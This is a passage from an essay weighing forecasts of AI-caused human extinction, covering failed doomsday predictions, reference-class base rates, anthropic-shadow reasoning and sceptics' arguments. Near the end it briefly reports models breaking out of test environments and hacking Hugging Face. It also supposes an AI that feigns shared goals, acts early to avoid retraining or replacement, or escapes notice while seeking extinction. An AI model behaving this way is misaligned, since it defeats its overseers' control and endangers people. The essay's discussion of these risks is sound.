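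Snow's deadline had passed by 1983, so only the 1962 incident can help to excuse his forecast, and it doesn't help much. *Wasn't Attlee wrong?* is a forum discussion of a similar forecast by Clement Attlee, Britain's prime minister when the first atomic bombs fell. One contributor grants that the close calls suggest a significant chance of war but points out that Attlee had said war was nearly certain. A forecaster who had put the chance at one in three could fairly say that we were lucky, but one who was certain of war has to believe that something almost impossible happened.

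An observation selection effect also distorts this part of the record, but it cannot explain why less drastic forecasts failed. Kennedy suggested in 1960 that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1964, but only five did. His error is better evidence for Mueller's case than humanity's survival is, because we would have been here to observe the outcome whether or not he was right.

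The theory of nuclear winter has also been partly tested. In the 1980s scientists warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight for years and cause worldwide famine. According to Palladium, smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and wildfire smoke that reached the stratosphere in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. Neither event closely resembled hundreds of burning cities, so these results weaken the theory without refuting it.

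### Disasters smaller than predicted

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that European civilisation would be wiped out in the next war, mainly by bombing. The war came seven years later, and bombers destroyed large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. According to Palladium, the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and newer weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to regain their earlier populations.

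Anyone who listened to Baldwin was better prepared for the 1940s than someone who expected peace. But as a forecast of what we would now call an existential catastrophe, his warning was as wrong as Miller's. Someone who warns about AI could be partly right in the same way, if AI caused a terrible disaster that most people survived.

### Warnings that came true and denials that did not

Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway builder, published six volumes on the future of war in 1898. He studied how far and how fast modern guns could fire and concluded that soldiers could no longer attack successfully across open ground. Armies would have to dig trenches, neither side would win quickly, and the strain would bring bankruptcy, hunger and revolution. The First World War largely went as he predicted on the Western Front, and by its end revolutions had overthrown the rulers of Russia, Germany and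 Austria-Hungary. Bloch mistakenly hoped that leaders who understood his argument would see that a great war had become impossible except as suicide.

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared about three months later. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, so the warning was right about the kind of disaster but its death toll was too high. Martin Rees had bet that bioterrorism or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020, and he was right only if the virus escaped from a laboratory.

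Leading experts have also been too confident when they dismissed a possibility. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and probably understood it better than anyone else alive, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Within a day the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, 13 years after the discovery of the neutron (Physics Today, 1978).

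### The argument from failed predictions

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, summarised the sceptics' argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), citing "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" as one reason to think people had plenty of time to make AI safe.

The success rate of apocalyptic predictions must be zero if "apocalypse" means human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a success. It is higher if the word covers any enormous disaster, as Bloch's forecast shows. Still, people who set dates for catastrophe have often been far too confident. We know this about Miller and Ehrlich from the errors in their reasoning as well as from our survival.

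Pessimists Archive argues by comparing Yudkowsky to Ehrlich. It describes both as confident men with academic friends and a message of helplessness, who have invested too much in their predictions to give them up. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before people admit that their reason for expecting it to end was wrong. Pessimists Archive predicts that Yudkowsky will never name a date by which he would admit this.

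The resemblance is a reason not to take Yudkowsky's word for anything, but readers can examine his argument without trusting him. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe should be able to answer Brand's question. Ehrlich set a deadline, missed it, and had no good answer. Yudkowsky has a partial one, because he predicts catastrophe only if someone builds superintelligence. Years without superintelligence therefore do not test his claim. A superintelligence built with present methods that left everyone alive would refute it, though nobody would survive the test if he is right.

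In 2024, Scott Alexander criticised a weaker version of the sceptics' argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had argued that we shouldn't fear AI because people once wrongly feared coffee. Alexander compared this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Anyone who looks for a false alarm will always find one, so one example is almost no evidence about the danger of AI.

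Alexander thinks a longer list of false alarms would not be enough either, because people also ignored many dangers for too long, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use the record as a rule of thumb, sceptics would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. He thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. He applies the same standard to his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn against being sure that superintelligence is impossible. Alexander liked the story until he noticed that it has the same flaw as the one about coffee, since many other denials, such as those of perpetual motion, have held up.

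*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), a LessWrong post by Algon, argues that many people who feared past changes correctly foresaw what they would lose. Few people now recite poetry from memory or sing together for entertainment, and children seldom roam alone. The people who warned of these losses would have minded them, even though we may not.

Some readers objected that Algon had also picked convenient examples. Others accepted the examples but said they concerned the decline of customs and morals, not extinction. The second objection is more damaging. The post shows that people who laugh at old warnings often forget what the warnings were about, but it gives no reason to think that people who predict extinction are usually right.

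A better comparison would consider who was worried and about what. At a conference in December 2024 the investor Sarah Guo said that everything "from trains to electricity" had once been considered the end of the world. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded the burial of overhead wires after one electrocuted a lineman in public in 1889, but these were fears about injuries to individuals. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, raised fears for the whole planet. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists explained in detail why it would not. There is no similar agreement that AI is safe, since many prominent researchers in the field are themselves warning about it.

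### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

Critics also accuse AI safety advocates of having already made predictions that failed. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at the same conference that the advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end.

The clearest failed forecast is one Yudkowsky made around 1999, when he was about 20. He expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to arrive "no later than 2010", and thought it would cause extinction by default. No such technology arrived. The forecast is fair evidence of how well he judges dates and dangers, although it was not about AI, which he then hoped to develop quickly.

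Several other supposed false alarms were precautions. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, because it feared that people would use it to spread misinformation. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as little as 10²³ calculations, although models trained with more were already in public use. These measures may have been excessive, but a person can support a precaution against something that will probably never happen.

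The open letter of March 2023 called for companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it did not predict a catastrophe by any date. The companies did not pause. They built much more powerful systems, and people did not lose control of civilisation. One would expect this outcome whether the risk from each new system was zero or 1%.

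When an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, nobody gave a convincing example. The search was not thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the advocate's views. Still, the lack of examples suggests that failed predictions are rarer than the critics imply.

Most of the dated statements about AI cannot be judged yet:

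- Pessimists Archive cites Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of them will start in 2027 or 2028.
- Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043.
- In February 2024, in an interview quoted in HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024), Yudkowsky said humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years". He added that it could be two years or ten. The two years have passed, and the ten will end in 2034.
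- In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an Atlantic article published in August of that year, Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter, said that people were two years away from something they could lose control over.

The same article describes *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and then wipes out humanity. *AI 2027* later added a clarification, which Palladium quotes, that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but that its authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. If AGI has not arrived by 2028, the forecast will not have failed, though many people who remember only the title will think it has.

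Palladium describes a pattern that goes back to *The Limits to Growth*. Careful thinkers publish a vivid scenario with many qualifications, journalists and activists repeat it without them, and when the catastrophe doesn't happen, it turns out that the thinkers never said it would. This is a reasonable complaint about how the warnings spread. It applies to *AI 2027*, whose authors chose the title, but less well to Yudkowsky. Palladium says he deliberately avoids giving dates, but his 2024 remark contains three.

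In the mid-2030s, forecasters will find it harder to explain away failed predictions. If AI capable of overpowering humanity still does not exist then, people could fairly say that those who expected it within a few years raised a false alarm. If it does exist and nobody has lost control of it, the forecasters will have correctly predicted the technology but overestimated the danger, unless the precautions they called for prevented a disaster.

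Their opponents' forecasts should be judged too. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a small project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many organisations. Yudkowsky later said events had gone further in his direction than he had expected, but an analysis on LessWrong, quoted by Longterm Wiki, concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better". Neither man's record is good enough to show whose predictions to trust now.

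Shermer wrote in 2017 that AI was developing much more slowly than predicted, and that this left time to build in checks at every stage. He quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars. This part of his argument has not held up, because AI has since advanced far faster than he described, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models break out of their test environments. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blames predictions of imminent AGI for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be, but he still thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be much time to prepare.

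## Turning past events into a probability

The failures of Miller and Ehrlich show that they reasoned badly, but we can't infer from them how likely an AI catastrophe is. To estimate a probability from past events, forecasters usually use reference class forecasting, which means taking the outside view and starting from a base rate.

Predicting from past events works well for things that people do repeatedly. In one experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who gave only a date, expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In Japan, students who expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline completed them one day before it. They remembered completing similar work in the past one day before the deadline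 too.

People who plan in detail tend to leave out interruptions, but the past frequency includes them, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what they will be. If a student writes every essay with the same habits, whatever delayed the last few will probably delay the next one. Superhuman AI has no such run of earlier cases, so a forecaster has to use events that resemble it only in some ways.

### Reference class tennis

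In 2010 a LessWrong contributor writing as taw applied the method to the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself and soon far surpasses people. Taw classed belief in the singularity with other beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Taw then invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI was probable.

Yudkowsky replied that taw's scepticism belonged in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which had also never been right. He was mocking the method, since either side can always answer with another class, and he called this "reference class tennis". If he had to pick a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the first appearance of minds that design things. Anyone who had expected the world to carry on as before would have been badly wrong both times. Robin Hanson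 preferred the class of sudden accelerations in economic growth, and concluded that after the next one the economy would double every week or two.

Several readers also disputed taw's rate of 0%. The Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, and some of the people who built it knew they were doing so. The rate is 0% only if the class consists mainly of religious prophecies and excludes correct predictions of technical change.

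Yudkowsky's more serious complaint was that people used "outside view" to end a conversation. If a student finished the last three essays a day or two before the deadline, it makes sense to predict the same for the next one and ignore the student's reasons for expecting otherwise. But someone who predicts an event decades away by picking one reference class out of a hundred has assumed the conclusion, and has no good reason to refuse to hear other arguments. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

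His complaint is fair, but reasoning about causes doesn't have a good record for predictions this far ahead either. One reader suggested collecting past long-range forecasts about technology and checking how many came true, which would at least replace the guessed success rates with measured ones.

### Several classes instead of one

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried many reference classes and compared the results. He takes the tennis objection seriously but doesn't think it is fatal. Some classes fit AI better than others, and comparing them shows which one someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low probability. He treats the numbers as a starting point to adjust, as the best forecasters do, according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*.

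This table gives the chance of extinction or a comparable failure in the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives, as implied by four of his classes. The averages are weighted because he trusts some cases more than others.

| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| New and more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
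| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological weapons. Bioterrorism has the highest estimated chance of killing everyone, at about 1 in 90,000 a year. Researchers got this estimate by fitting a curve to much smaller attacks and extending it to eight billion deaths. Freitas-Groff expects estimates based on these threats to understate the danger from AI, because it is hard to kill every last person by accident and easier for a system that pursues a goal. They could also overstate it, since scientists have better evidence that a large asteroid could kill everyone than that AI could.

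Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the class of new species, because people already compare our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after humans reached them. If superhuman AI treated us as humans treated those animals, our chance of extinction would be about 50%. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he can tell, the other seven have not wiped out any species. The same extinctions therefore give an average of 6.25% if every great ape counts as a newly intelligent species, and 0.11% if all 450 or so primates count.

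Someone who expects AI to surpass people by as much as people surpass other apes can reasonably object to this averaging. Freitas-Groff accepts that the exceptional case is also the most intelligent species, which might mean AI is even more dangerous. Speed may matter too, since humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia.

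A reader of the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested a closer comparison, with the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff replied that we drove perhaps one of about 18 such species to extinction, the Neanderthals, or roughly 6%. He left this comparison out because the evidence was too unclear, and he thought changes in climate explained most of those extinctions.

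Product defects are a much weaker guide. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years, but most recalls involve no risk of death, and a faulty car kills a few people at most. The lowest figure, 1 in 5 billion, is the estimated chance of dying from contaminated or otherwise recalled meat. The two figures differ by a factor of almost three billion, mainly because one is for recalls and the other is for deaths. Freitas-Groff considers product defects one of his least informative classes.

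### Inventions that people survived

No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't mean the chance of one doing so is zero, just as seven safe flights don't show that planes never crash. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a prior probability and updates it using the historical record.

Suppose that every threatening invention has the same unknown chance p of causing extinction. A Beta distribution can describe our uncertainty about p before we look at the record. It has two parameters, a and b, its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its average is a/(a + b). The chance of surviving one invention is 1 − p, so surviving n of them multiplies the density by (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, and the new average is

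a/(a + b + n).

Freitas-Groff sets a and b to 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). This gives 6.25% for 7 inventions, 5% for 9, and 0.61% for 81.

His three published estimates, 6.33%, 5.0% and 0.61%, correspond to about these numbers of inventions. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. Counting each invention separately gives the lowest estimate, while grouping similar ones gives 5%. For the highest, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and applied that share to the past. The estimate therefore varies tenfold depending on how he counts threats, including whether he treats two related weapons as one threat or two.

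The prior matters just as much. This table shows how the estimate changes with other values of a and b.

| Prior | Before any record | After 7 inventions | After 9 | After 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = 5 | 50% | 29% | 26% | 5.5% |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 50% | 11% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 50% | 6.25% | 5% | 0.61% |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | 10% | 1.25% | 1% | 0.12% |
| a = 0.01, b = 0.99 | 1% | 0.125% | 0.1% | 0.012% |

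The second row is Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used in his argument with MacAskill. The first three rows start at 50%, but larger values of a and b mean a firmer initial belief, which takes more evidence to change. In the last three rows a + b = 1, so surviving n inventions divides the starting probability by n + 1. After seven safe inventions, 50% becomes 6.25% and 1% becomes 0.125%. We can't tell from the record which starting probability was right.

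A record this short doesn't rule out very high rates either. If every threatening invention had a 48% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still survive seven of them about 1% of the time. Freitas-Groff thinks his 6% should perhaps be an upper limit, since it ignores all other evidence, including humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. But the calculation covers only the first 50 years after each invention, so it would count humanity as having survived a weapon invented in 1945 even if that weapon destroyed humanity in 2060.

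### The overall range

Freitas-Groff concludes that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. The figures behind this range are for the first 50 years of superhuman AI, so they would be lower for anyone who doubts that it will arrive.

The choice of average alone can change the result by a factor of more than a hundred. His ordinary weighted average across all the classes is about 3.75%, while the geometric mean is about 0.03%. An ordinary average depends mostly on the largest numbers, whereas a geometric mean gives very small ones much more influence. For 10% and 0.001%, for example, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Forecasters disagree about which is better for combining probabilities.

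The range is too wide to serve as a forecast, but it makes extreme views somewhat harder to justify. Only the human record with large animals implies a 50% or higher chance of extinction itself, so someone with a P(doom) of 99% must get most of that certainty from arguments about AI. Someone who thinks the risk is too remote to consider also needs such arguments, because several of the classes imply a risk of a few percent. Freitas-Groff's own estimates are higher than those he derived from past events.

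He was more surprised by how much of the world AI might control. His estimates of that share ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16–26%, far above the figures for extinction. Humans are a tiny part of life on Earth but use about half of its land. Companies and governments, which he treats as rough examples of superhuman intelligence, hold most of the world's assets. No invention has caused human extinction, but a few have transformed the world, so this outcome has a base rate above zero.

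Freitas-Groff explained in a forum reply that the 5–60% figure estimates how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. This is different from the chance that people lose control. If people decide what those systems do, AI could be enormously important without taking anything away from them. The estimate also mixes shares of resources with probabilities of transformation, which are different quantities.

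The result still matters for the risk of existential catastrophe, which Freitas-Groff places between his extinction figures and his control figures. He thinks a future in which people survive but AI confines them to Earth, by force or manipulation, could be ten times as likely as extinction.

Some of his data are now out of date. He used a 2017 McKinsey report and an April 2023 Goldman Sachs report to project the share of the economy that AI might run. His data on AI accidents are equally old. To judge how quickly AI might do what took humans thousands of years, he used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive and how much computing it would need. New data would mainly change the estimates of AI's economic share and of the risk in its first ten years. The extinction figures depend more on the fate of the mammoths and the list of past inventions, which are much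 less likely to need revision.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Freitas-Groff mentions the observation selection effect as a reason to be wary of the low risk estimates for natural threats. Only survivors can examine the record, so a record without human extinction seems to be weaker evidence of safety than it normally would be.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) try to measure the bias. Suppose that a giant volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in 5 of the other 50. Only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. If they always killed everyone, no survivors would find one in their past, however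 common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probabilities estimated from history for events that would certainly destroy us. They call the range of catastrophes hidden from us in this way the anthropic shadow.

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerator experiments would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at even higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find an intact Earth however high the risk. They prefer an argument by Max Tegmark and Bostrom based on when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests a rate below one in a billion per year.

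Others have used the shadow to defend predictions of doom. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, argues that prophets of doom might be reliable for all we know, because people can only look back on the prophecies that failed.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that this reasoning leaves out half the evidence. Survivors of a dangerous world do tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true risk would suggest. But people are also much less likely to survive in a dangerous world, so our survival is evidence that our world is fairly safe. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel exactly.

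Suppose that geologists look back over 11 periods of a million years each and find one eruption, which people survived. The chance of surviving an eruption is again 10%. If the risk of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period in one world and 1 in 11 in another, then among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely in the more dangerous world. This is the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely in the safer world. Together, these two factors favour the safer world by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over an even chance by the same amount.

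The factor of 5.5 is a correct comparison of the true risk with what survivors can expect to find, but survivors want to know the true risk given what they have found.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. She would have existed whatever happened here, so she can use our geological record in the ordinary way. Jack, a human who knows the same facts, has the same evidence about volcanoes, except that he knows he is Jack and not Jill. Knowing this seems to give him no reason to change his estimate.

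A defender of the shadow could compare us to someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes. The net would catch only large fish however many small ones were in the pond, so the catch is no evidence about the number of small fish. Thomas replies that this depends on what else the person knows. If they know the net was designed to catch every fish in that pond, its large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, our existence is evidence against fatal eruptions being common, because it would have been unlikely if they were.

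Thomas's argument requires people to match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, and he admits that philosophers dispute this. But the self-sampling assumption, which leads to the doomsday argument, does not necessarily support the anthropic shadow. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* uses that assumption to compare two equally likely levels of nuclear risk, one that gave humanity a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War and one that gave it a 90% chance. Our survival reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 1.1%.

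Thomas's argument is stronger, so a clean record counts as evidence in the usual way. A short record still proves little, but smaller catastrophes, which people survive to count, can add evidence. Ćirković and colleagues suggest checking the rate of giant asteroid impacts against smaller craters and against craters elsewhere in the solar system, though they warn that such averages hide changes in the rate over time. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts disasters that reduced a population by at least 1%. Their frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, and disasters that killed 10% happened about once every five centuries. Neither method can show whether the pattern continues up to extinction.

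There have been too few smaller AI disasters to estimate the probability of a much larger one. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from a database of accidents involving AI systems, but at most a few dozen had killed anyone, and none of the curves he fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test.

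## Arguments that AI will probably not end humanity

Past events are compatible with anything from a tiny risk to a substantial one, so people who expect humanity to survive AI mostly rely on arguments about AI itself. Some of these arguments are reasons to think extinction is less likely, while others are only reasons to expect the danger later or to distrust the people who warn of it.

### Many things would have to go wrong

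For AI to kill everyone, somebody has to build a system far more capable than people, the system has to pursue something incompatible with human survival, and every attempt to stop it has to fail. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues that sceptics therefore need only one of their objections to be right. Suppose there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that at least one is right.

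Hanania lists eight objections he finds plausible, with probabilities he admits he made up. He intends each objection to refute the argument that AI will end humanity, but some would only weaken it.

| Objection | Hanania's probability | Would it rule out a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% | No, because a modest advantage might be enough |
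| Aligning AI turns out to be fairly easy | 30% | Mostly, though people could still misuse AI |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% | No, because someone might |
| AI is benevolent by nature | 10% | Yes |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with people | 10% | Only while people have something to offer |
| Several AIs keep each other in check | 10% | Not if they cooperate against people |
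| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | Yes, if it stops soon enough |
| "Intelligence" is not a single general ability | 35% | No, because specialised systems could work together |

If the eight objections are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is about 12%.

Hanania acknowledges that the objections are not independent, and suspects that the third is part of the second and that the first and last are close to each other. If the ten objections were either all right or all wrong, the chance that at least one was right would be 20%, the same as for a single objection. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that each objection has a 38% chance of being right if it is easy and a 2% chance if it is hard. Each objection still has a 20% chance on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten is right falls from 89% to about 59%.

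The calculation also assumes that any correct objection would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. If a correct objection had only a 50% chance of preventing it, ten independent objections would prevent it about 65% of the time.

Hanania thinks the case for doom would look even weaker if he divided his objections further, for example by listing all the ways people might solve alignment. But dividing an objection cannot make it more probable. If there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy, the ways it could be easy must together account for that 30%.

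One of Hanania's readers made the reverse argument, that AI could kill everyone in several ways and humanity has to avoid all of them. With ten independent routes to extinction, each with a probability of 5%, the total risk would be about 40%. Like Hanania's calculation, this one wrongly assumes independence. Nearly all the routes require very capable AI, so they would all be impossible if nobody could build it. A sound estimate has to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route, with each step's probability depending on the steps before it, and then combine the routes.

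The argument is effective against near-certainty. To be 99% sure of catastrophe despite ten independent objections, a person would have to give each objection only about a 0.1% chance of being right. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the same few facts about AI refute all the objections at once, but then their case depends almost entirely on being right about those facts. The argument does much less to show that the risk is small. Hanania's own result of 12% is within the range Hinton gives when he warns about AI.

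### AI may spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people will adopt it, adapt to it and keep control of it much as people did with electricity and the internet. They count both of those as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

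In a slide presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from product development, early adoption, and society's adaptation. Large language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who use AI to make simple apps are early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and products, and points out that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. Adaptation is usually the slowest stage because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and production lines.

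If this is right, an AI gains power over important things only when people give it that power, which they do after it has proved reliable with less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. They argue that an AI that misunderstood its orders so badly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. But this argument doesn't cover an AI that understands its orders perfectly and only pretends to share the purpose behind them.

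The events of 2026 support part of the thesis. Ordinary businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than its abilities have grown, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Those abilities were also uneven in June, when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously tested could complete. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

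AI companies are adopting the technology much faster than other businesses. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

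This matters because the most feared route to superintelligence runs through AI companies rather than hospitals, courts or factories. If AI can improve AI, that improvement does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. A harmful system may also be able to do damage before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without the platform's managers first having to decide that AI was reliable enough to trust.

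Critics also dispute the word "normal". The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI that chief executives could rely on for most or all of their big decisions. An executive could legally remain in charge of such a company while understanding little of what it did. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity. Engineers could predict what a current would do in a new building before they switched it on.

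Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that interest in their view surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because one product should not change anybody's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one impressive model does not refute it. A better test is how soon organisations let AI make consequential decisions that nobody reviews.

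The thesis therefore gives good reasons to expect the economy to transform slowly, but weaker reasons to expect the danger to grow as slowly, because a few companies could create that danger before most others had changed much.

### Killing everyone is hard

Marcus does not think machines are trying to take over the world, though he presumes superintelligence will exist eventually. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted people dead, somebody would still have to explain how it could kill everyone. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers the attempt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best so far, but still weak and unconvincing. He also thinks that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know little about how wars work.

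People are numerous, live almost everywhere and can survive without electricity or computers. They would also take extreme measures against an enemy trying to exterminate them. A machine would have to plan for all this with incomplete information. It would still need experiments, however fast it could think, because reasoning alone cannot supply missing measurements. A new weapon would probably need trials, which take time, sometimes fail and may attract attention.

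In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They thought nuclear war very unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI launched every warhead. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. But the researchers could not rule out extinction by disease, or by the mass production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. To succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, get people's help or escape their notice, and keep itself running after humans were gone.

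The RAND study makes accidental extinction by AI look unlikely and shows how much a deliberate attempt would involve. But its comparison with past disasters is limited, because survivors of a plague or a nuclear war can hide, recover and rebuild, whereas a superintelligence would still be there after its attack. The 800,000 survivors might face a second disease, or find that machines had occupied the land and power supplies they needed.

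When asked how an AI would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to chess, where a weak player cannot predict a strong program's moves but can safely predict that it will win. This comparison assumes that both sides start with similar pieces. A brilliant player who began with only a king and two pawns could lose to a beginner. An AI's starting position would depend on how much of the world's machinery, money and communications people had already connected to it.

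Permanent domination by an AI or a dictator could also be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived. Marcus's argument is therefore a much better objection to forecasts of extinction, particularly by 2030, than to the wider fear of losing control.

### Early failures may bring corrections

Sceptics who expect gradual progress think that hostile systems, if there are any, will appear well before unbeatable ones. The early hostile systems would attempt some harm, fail and reveal the danger. Governments would respond with stricter laws and closer monitoring, companies would spend more on safety, and the next hostile system would face a harder task. If defences improved faster than the attackers, no system could ever win.

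Hiding until it is strong enough to succeed is risky for a hostile AI, because developers may retrain it or replace it with a more capable model that has different goals. It might therefore act early, with a poor chance of success. Sceptics also doubt that many systems will pursue a single goal whatever the consequences. Developers keep the systems that do useful work and discard those that cause trouble, and an AI whose goal is to do a reasonably good job in a reasonable time has no need to seize power.

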